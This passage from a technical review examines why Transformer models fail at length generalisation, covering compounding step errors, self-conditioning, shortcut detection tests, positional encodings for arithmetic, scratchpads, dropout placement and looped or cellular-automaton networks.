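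For example, suppose w is 0.000002, the write scores 1 higher than the last token because of its content, and the other terms cancel. At length 500, the extra term adds 0.5 to the last token's score, so attention stays on the write. At length 1,000 it adds 2, and attention moves to the last token, which is wrong. Training on short strings does little to remove such a small w. The result covers only this simple design, but it fits the drifting attention that the team saw in a network of this kind.

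### How errors compound

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues prove two results about calculations with many steps. In both, ε is the chance that a step goes wrong when its input is right.

The first result covers n separate steps whose results the model then combines. For 47 × 86, for instance, it adds the partial products 282 and 3760. The proof assumes that errors in the separate steps are independent and that the model never makes a mistake in combining them. It also assumes that wrong parts give the right total with a probability of at most c. This could happen here if the model wrote 292 and 3750, which also add up to 4042. Then

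chance of success ≤ c + (1 − c)(1 − ε)ⁿ

If c is negligible, the limit is just (1 − ε)ⁿ, which for a 1% error rate and 100 steps is the familiar 37%.

The second result covers n steps in a row, each of which uses the result of the one before. Here c is the highest possible chance that a step gives the right result after the previous result was wrong. If s_n is the chance of being right after n steps, then

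s_n ≤ (1 − ε) s_{n−1} + c (1 − s_{n−1})

The first term covers staying right and the second covers recovering. If c + ε is less than 1, applying this repeatedly gives

s_n ≤ c/(c + ε) + (1 − ε − c/(c + ε)) (1 − ε − c)^{n−1}

The last term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the upper limit on success tends to c/(c + ε). With an error rate of 1% and a 0.1% chance of recovery, that is 0.001/0.011, or about 9%:

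| Steps | No recovery | 0.1% chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 39.2% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9.1% |

The paper's informal statements wrongly describe the probability of failure as decreasing exponentially with n, but the proofs show that the upper bound on the probability of success decreases. The informal formula for consecutive steps also omits a c/(c + ε) term that appears in the appendix proof. Without this term, the probability of success would tend to zero even with recovery.

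A small change in the chance of recovery, c, makes a large difference to the limit. If c is 1%, equal to the error rate, the limit is 50%. If c is 10%, the limit is 91%.

Dziri and colleagues argue that c is usually much smaller than ε, because a step with many possible results will rarely produce the right one by luck from a wrong input. This is reasonable for a long product but not for a running parity, where a second mistake cancels the first. For parity, c equals ε, so accuracy tends to 50%, the level of guessing. Their argument also considers only lucky recoveries, but a model that can still read its earlier steps might detect a mistake and correct it.

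Neither result depends on how Transformers work. Any procedure with a fixed error rate and no way to recover will eventually fail, so what matters in practice is how low the error rate is. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same mathematics to make a more optimistic point. With a constant step accuracy p and no corrections, a model completes a task of length H with probability s when

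H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and at 99.99%, about 6,930. A gain of less than one percentage point can therefore make the task length it completes at that rate a hundred times longer.

### Whether errors are constant and independent

To test these assumptions, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But when answering without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

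Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. Their accuracy fell as the share of earlier errors rose, so their errors were not independent. The team calls this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

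Self-conditioning cannot explain the first mistake, because until then the history contains no errors. If one mistake fails the task, the chance of success depends only on how accurate the model is when its history is correct. For the largest models, that accuracy hardly changed over 100 turns, so it may be reasonable to assume that their error rate is constant up to the first error. Smaller models became less accurate even when their history was correct.

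Accuracy can fall more suddenly when the error rate per step rises than when it stays constant. Suppose the error rate starts near zero and rises by 0.02 percentage points with each step, perhaps because attention becomes more diluted. The chance of success after 100 steps is about 36%, almost the same as with a constant 1% error rate. After 200 steps, it is under 2%, compared with 13% at the constant rate. A steep fall in accuracy alone therefore does not show that a model has learned a shortcut.

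### Whether models correct their mistakes

Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers, and removing the history also helped models that answered directly, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning models found and repaired the mistakes. Asking the models that answered directly to check their own answers did not fully remove self-conditioning.

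Reasoning also let models complete many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. But a model can add numbers in any order and in groups, so this test doesn't require a chain of 2,176 dependent steps. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

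Pushkin and Abbé's experiments on Checker Jumping show that being able to revise moves can help a model. When each move was a separate request, a model could neither copy nor correct its past mistakes. Asking for eight moves at once made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy steps and more accurate on the hardest ones. The suggested reason is that a wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to revise it.

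### How to tell slips from a shortcut

Several tests can separate random slips from a shortcut when a curve of accuracy against length cannot:

| Test | Independent slips | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the same problem several times | Errors occur at different steps | The same step usually goes wrong |
| Take a majority vote at each step | Most errors disappear | Most errors remain |
| Compare problems of the same length | Accuracy is similar | Accuracy is low where the shortcut gives a wrong answer |
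| Add steps on which the shortcut works | Accuracy falls | Accuracy changes little |
| Examine the wrong answers | They vary | They match the shortcut's answers |

Voting is a useful test because it makes rare errors rarer and frequent errors more frequent. If a model is wrong 8% of the time at a step, a majority of five independent answers is wrong less than 0.5% of the time. If it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time.

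In Pushkin and Abbé's tests, GPT-5.2 with voting on single moves solved every Checker Jumping puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour, none with 15, 96% with 16 and none with 17. Independent errors at a constant rate could not produce this pattern, because a puzzle with 16 checkers of each colour takes more moves than one with 15.

But errors can recur at the same step without a shortcut. In this case, they came mostly from miscounting rows of identical checkers, and dilution can cause repeated errors too. Researchers can check for dilution by adding distractors while keeping the number of steps the same.

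The first two tests also require the network's answers to the same input to vary. A network that always picks its most probable token makes the same mistake every time, whatever the cause, so researchers have to compare different problems of the same length, such as all-ones numbers and other binary numbers in the successor task.

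## Experiments that change the data, the input format or the architecture

A more direct way to find out why a network fails on longer inputs is to change one suspected cause, retrain the network and see whether it still fails. If accuracy recovers, that factor was part of the cause. But a change can also help by doing part of the task for the network, so interpreting the result requires knowing exactly what the change supplies.

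### Marking which digits belong together

To add 47 and 86 written on one line, a network must match the 7 with the 6 three tokens later. In a sum of two 20-digit numbers, matching digits are 21 tokens apart. A network that has learned to attend a fixed distance back will combine the wrong digits in longer numbers, even if it adds and carries correctly.

Several groups tested this explanation by changing the positional encoding. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), Samy Jelassi and colleagues used relative encodings, which mark the distance between two tokens instead of each token's place in the sequence. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues (2024) combined a relative encoding with reversed digits and a label for each digit's place.

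Two other methods from 2024 line up the digits directly. Abacus embeddings, which Sean McLeish and colleagues designed, number the digits separately within each number. Position coupling, by Hanseul Cho and colleagues, gives the same position to all digits with the same place value, including those in the answer. The table shows how far each method extended addition:

| Method | Digits in training | Digits in test | Ratio |
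|---|---|---|---|
| Relative encoding | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| Relative encoding with labelled digits | Up to 40 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Abacus | Up to 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Position coupling | Up to 30 | 200 | 6.7 |

With Abacus embeddings, accuracy on 100-digit sums reached 99% in the best case. This is strong evidence that failing to match the digits was a large part of the problem with addition. The result is also consistent with Huang and colleagues' prediction that addition won't generalize to longer numbers, because that prediction applies to networks with learned position vectors or none, and neither setup indicates which digits match.

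But with Abacus and position coupling, the designers rather than the model match digits that have the same place value, which is part of the algorithm for addition. The gains can also be unreliable. Zhou's team found that results on longer sums varied widely between training runs that differed only in their starting weights or the order of the data.

Relative encodings did not solve multiplication, so Jelassi and colleagues added 10 to 50 long examples to the training data. Models otherwise trained on five-digit by three-digit problems could then multiply 35-digit numbers by three-digit ones. The added examples probably helped the models use what they had already learned at unfamiliar positions, since so few could hardly have taught multiplication from scratch. This is not strictly length generalisation, because the models had seen long problems in training.

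### Writing out the steps

In early tests by Anil and colleagues, models fine-tuned to write out intermediate steps on a scratchpad still failed on longer problems, although writing out the steps should help if the failures come from skipping them. The large gains came when a big pre-trained model also saw worked examples in its prompt.

Liu and colleagues combined a scratchpad with a recency bias, which lowers attention scores for more distant tokens. To update an automaton, a network needs only the latest state and the next symbol. The scratchpad supplies the state, and the bias makes the network less likely to recompute it from the whole string. Unlike an ordinary Transformer, this one stayed perfectly accurate on parity and nested brackets in tests of up to 128 symbols.

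Randomly shifting the positions and removing the positional encoding both helped much less. The network succeeds when it works step by step with a scratchpad, which supports the idea that the rest of the failure comes from the shortcut.

The experiment combined written states with a bias towards recent tokens, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The remedy also loses the main advantage of a computational shortcut, because the network again needs as many sequential steps as there are symbols. The bias should be less useful for copying or addition, where the next token the network needs may be far back.

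Writing out steps also makes the text longer, which can itself cause failures. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (ICML 2026) tests this on Sudoku, using small Transformers that learned to write out a search that tries digits and backtracks from dead ends. Transformers that regularly replaced their written steps with a summary reliably solved very hard puzzles, while those of the same size that kept every step failed once the text passed a certain length.

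Both kinds of network carried out the same search, so the difficulty of the search alone can't explain the failure. Larger networks did better on long texts, but using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers made almost no difference. This suggests that the failure comes from the length of the text and the size of the network rather than from rounding errors. Scratchpad experiments therefore need careful interpretation, since a network may fail because its notes are too long.

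### More varied training data

When two rules fit the training data equally well, more varied data can eliminate one. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simple task. Each sequence contains a trigger token twice, and the network has to copy the token that followed the first trigger.

In training, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the copied token and the second trigger. If there are three in each place, the sequence up to and including the second trigger is nine tokens long and the answer is always the fifth. The network can find the first trigger and copy the token after it, as an induction head does, or it can just copy the middle token.

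Kawata and colleagues prove that the choice depends on how varied the sequences are. Let ℓ be the number of irrelevant tokens in each place and q_ℓ the share of training sequences with that number. They define

R = max_ℓ (q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ / ℓ)

To use the shortcut, the network has to learn a separate link for every length, such as from position 9 to position 5 or from position 11 to position 6. The numerator of R measures the strongest of these links. Sequences of every length strengthen the rule of looking for the trigger, and the denominator measures their combined effect. If R is small enough, the trained network looks for the trigger, but if R is too large, it fails on some sequences where the answer isn't in the middle. The threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the number of different triggers, because each trigger gets only a share of the examples.

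If all the sequences have the same length, R is 1. It falls to about 0.27 when ℓ takes the six values from 3 to 8 equally often, and to about 0.20 when it takes the six values from 10 to 15 equally often. Longer sequences therefore help even when the number of different lengths stays the same.

In the experiments, the team moved the first trigger away from its usual place. Networks with more varied training data got more answers right and answered with the middle token less often. This is good evidence that networks learn the shortcut, because the shortcut predicts which wrong answer they give. The proof covers only a one-layer network after a single large training step for each of its two weight matrices, but a three-layer Transformer with ordinary training showed a similar, more gradual change. None of the test sequences were longer than those in training, so the results concern which rule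 a network learns and don't directly test length generalisation.

*Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) found a positional shortcut that fails on longer inputs. The task lists coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, then gives each shape a label and asks for the label of the red one. A 12-layer Transformer trained on lists of up to eight objects had perfect accuracy at those lengths but 37.2% accuracy on longer lists.

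The team continued training the same network with pictures of the shapes in place of the written list, and then with a mixture of pictures and text. The training examples still contained no more than eight objects. The network's accuracy on longer written lists rose to 69.5%.

Pictures change two things. They have no fixed reading order, so a rule based on an object's place in the list stops working. They also take up many more tokens than a written description, which exposes the network to higher positions. To separate these effects, Buzeta and colleagues trained some networks on text with extra tokens that attention had to ignore, which spread the objects over more positions:

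| Further training | Accuracy on longer written lists |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Extra tokens | 57.5% |
| Pictures | 69.5% |
| Pictures and extra tokens | 83.6% |

Each change helped on its own, and the two together helped more, so unfamiliar positions and the shortcut appear to be separate causes. Activation patching supports this explanation. In its last layer, the text-only network found objects almost entirely by their place in the list, while the network trained on pictures relied mostly on their colour and shape. That network still relied mostly on colour and shape after the written lists returned, although its exact strategy varied with the image encoder and the random seed. Even the best combination got about one answer in six wrong.

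The same pattern appears in larger models, but the evidence is weaker because the models compared differ in much more than whether they were trained on images. Qwen3-VL-8B, which can process images, scored 76.0% on a text-only retrieval task, compared with 62.6% for Qwen3-8B, the language model it builds on.

In the flip-flop experiments, Liu and colleagues found that adding the rare types of string to the training mixture greatly reduced the errors. Larger networks, more training and more data of the original kind also reduced them, but by orders of magnitude less, so missing examples were a major cause of the errors. However, the new mixture included strings like those in the tests, so the improvement doesn't show that the network got better at handling unfamiliar cases.

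Other changes often helped with only one type of string. On sparse strings, the changes that worked best were focusing attention and heavy dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers in the hidden vectors to zero during training. On dense strings, fixed position vectors helped most. Liu and colleagues found it very hard to find a setting that reliably improved both, which suggests that the two types of error have partly different causes.

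### Dropout and overfitting to length

Dropout also helped in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, the October 2026 paper in which performance on long texts peaked partway through training and then declined. If the decline is a form of overfitting, standard methods against overfitting should reduce it. Weight decay made the decline worse, but averaging weights from several points in training and randomly dropping attention weights both gave moderate gains on longer texts. Dropout in the hidden vectors can help much more, but according to the paper, its usual placement in Transformers limits the benefit.

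When dropout removes a share p of the numbers, it enlarges the rest to keep the average the same. But layer normalisation then rescales the whole vector, and the enlarged numbers make it shrink too much. In a simplified model, the average signal in training is smaller than in use by a factor of

1 / √(1 + κp / (1 − p))

Here κ is the ratio of the mean square of the part that dropout affects to the mean square of the whole vector. If p is 0.3 and κ is 0.5, the factor is 0.91, so the signal in training is about 9% too small. Applying dropout after the normalisation avoids this.

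The team tested both placements on SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They continued its training on texts of 4,000 tokens and then tested it on longer ones. The needle test asks for one hidden fact, and RULER is a broader set of long-text tasks:

| Dropout | Needle, 4,000 tokens | Needle, 8,000 | Needle, 256,000 | RULER, 4,000 | RULER, 8,000 | RULER, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
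| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Before normalisation | 100 | 82.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| After normalisation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |

The two dropout rows use the same rate, 30%, so the difference between them comes from the placement. This supports the view that part of the failure comes from training rather than from the architecture. But the needle test is very easy, and the RULER scores still fall steeply with length. Dropout also lowered the RULER score at the training length by 9 points. A modified version of dropout that keeps both the average and the spread of the signal constant reduced this loss to about 6 points.

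Dropout also doesn't replace a suitable positional scheme. In all the models in the table, some layers could attend only to the latest 4,000 tokens, which kept the distances in those layers within the training range. The first row shows that this limit alone wasn't enough, but the table doesn't show how dropout would work without it.

Another experiment helps separate overfitting from diluted attention. The team trained SmolLM3 on texts of 8,000 tokens and tested it on learning from examples in prompts of up to 512,000 tokens. With the modified dropout, it scored 68.0 at 512,000 tokens. When the team also increased the attention scores with length to counteract dilution, it scored 76.2. Since this improved on dropout alone, the two remedies probably address different causes. Dropout also helped Mamba2, a recurrent model without softmax attention, which is further evidence that dilution isn't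 the whole problem.

Zhou and colleagues, however, found that a dropout rate of 20% severely damaged length generalisation in addition, and they trained their models without dropout. The newer paper attributes this damage to the usual placement of dropout, but its main experiments don't include addition, so it isn't yet known whether the new placement would help there.

### Repeating one step

Designers can build a repeated step into a network, as in a looped Transformer, instead of encouraging the network to learn one. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), Ying Fan and colleagues let the number of loops grow with the input and found that these networks worked much better on longer inputs than ordinary ones did, on tasks such as parity and addition. Their method requires knowing during training how many loops each problem needs. Repetition alone isn't enough for every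 task, since the looped network in *The Lagrangian Brain* failed on long sequences of permutations.

Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, goes further and drops attention. His network is a cellular automaton, a row or grid of cells that all follow the same rule, in which each cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its neighbours. After every step, the network rounds the values to fixed states, which removes small errors before they can accumulate. Wei reports 100% accuracy on million-digit additions after training on lengths of up to 16. These additions are far longer than those in any of the Transformer results, but information in the network can move only between neighbouring cells.

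In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency*, Wei applies the same approach to binary multiplication. He writes one number along each side of a grid and puts the product of the corresponding bits in each cell. The cells then pass their values diagonally towards the first column, which adds them up and carries. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, all four products are 1. The first column changes as follows:

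| Step | Ones | Twos | Fours | Eights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first step, the other two products come from the second column. In the next two steps, each 2 becomes a 0 and carries 1 to the next place. The last row gives 8 + 1 = 9.

A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits and made no mistakes at any tested length up to 4,096 bits. Wei tested only 50 pairs at each of the longer lengths, so the tests could have missed an error rate of a few per cent at any one length. But all eight of these lengths were free of errors, and all ten training runs at this network size succeeded.

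He concludes that multiplication only seems to require connections between distant digits because researchers write the numbers in a line. The paper is a preprint by a single author and names no journal or conference that has reviewed it. The main objection is that the setup supplies much of the algorithm:

- The grid already contains every partial product, in positions that make them easy to line up.
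- Each cell's input includes a signal that says whether its value is odd or even, which is what the network needs to write a digit and carry.
- Training uses the true rule to generate intermediate grids, and the network only has to predict the next one.

The network therefore learns to shift values and carry, one step at a time. Bai and colleagues' running-sum objective also supplied intermediate results, but their network still had to determine which digits to multiply.

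The grid layout alone wasn't enough, since three Transformers with different positional encodings, a Mamba network and an MLP all used it and still failed on longer numbers. Wei writes that all five had learned the single step perfectly and failed only when they had to repeat it. This is hard to believe for two of them. The MLP processes only one cell at a time, and the Transformer without a positional encoding has no information about which cells are neighbours, so neither could predict what would flow into a cell.

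The cellular automaton also differs from the Transformers in more than its restriction to neighbouring cells, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that restriction. Testing a Transformer that could attend only to neighbouring cells would show whether the restriction makes the difference.

### Which causes the remedies support

The evidence for unfamiliar or badly matched positions as a cause of failure is the broadest, because changing the positions improved accuracy on addition, parity and the coloured shapes. The change almost solved addition at some lengths, but many errors remained on the other two tasks. Those tasks also gave the network an easier rule to learn, and only written states or pictures moved the network away from that rule. The tests of dropout and attention scaling support two further causes, overfitting to the training length and diluted attention, mainly in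 tasks that involve finding information in long texts.

Many of the most successful remedies apply to only one type of task. Abacus embeddings and position coupling require the designer to know which digits belong together. Wei's grid is specific to multiplication, and the running-sum objective works only when someone can identify the missing quantity. The recency-biased scratchpad suits automata because their latest state contains everything needed for the next step.

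More varied data and dropout require less knowledge of the algorithm, but they leave more errors. The main exception is the needle test, where dropout gave perfect scores at 64 times the training length. Even these remedies don't work reliably across tasks, since the dropout results for retrieval and addition conflict.
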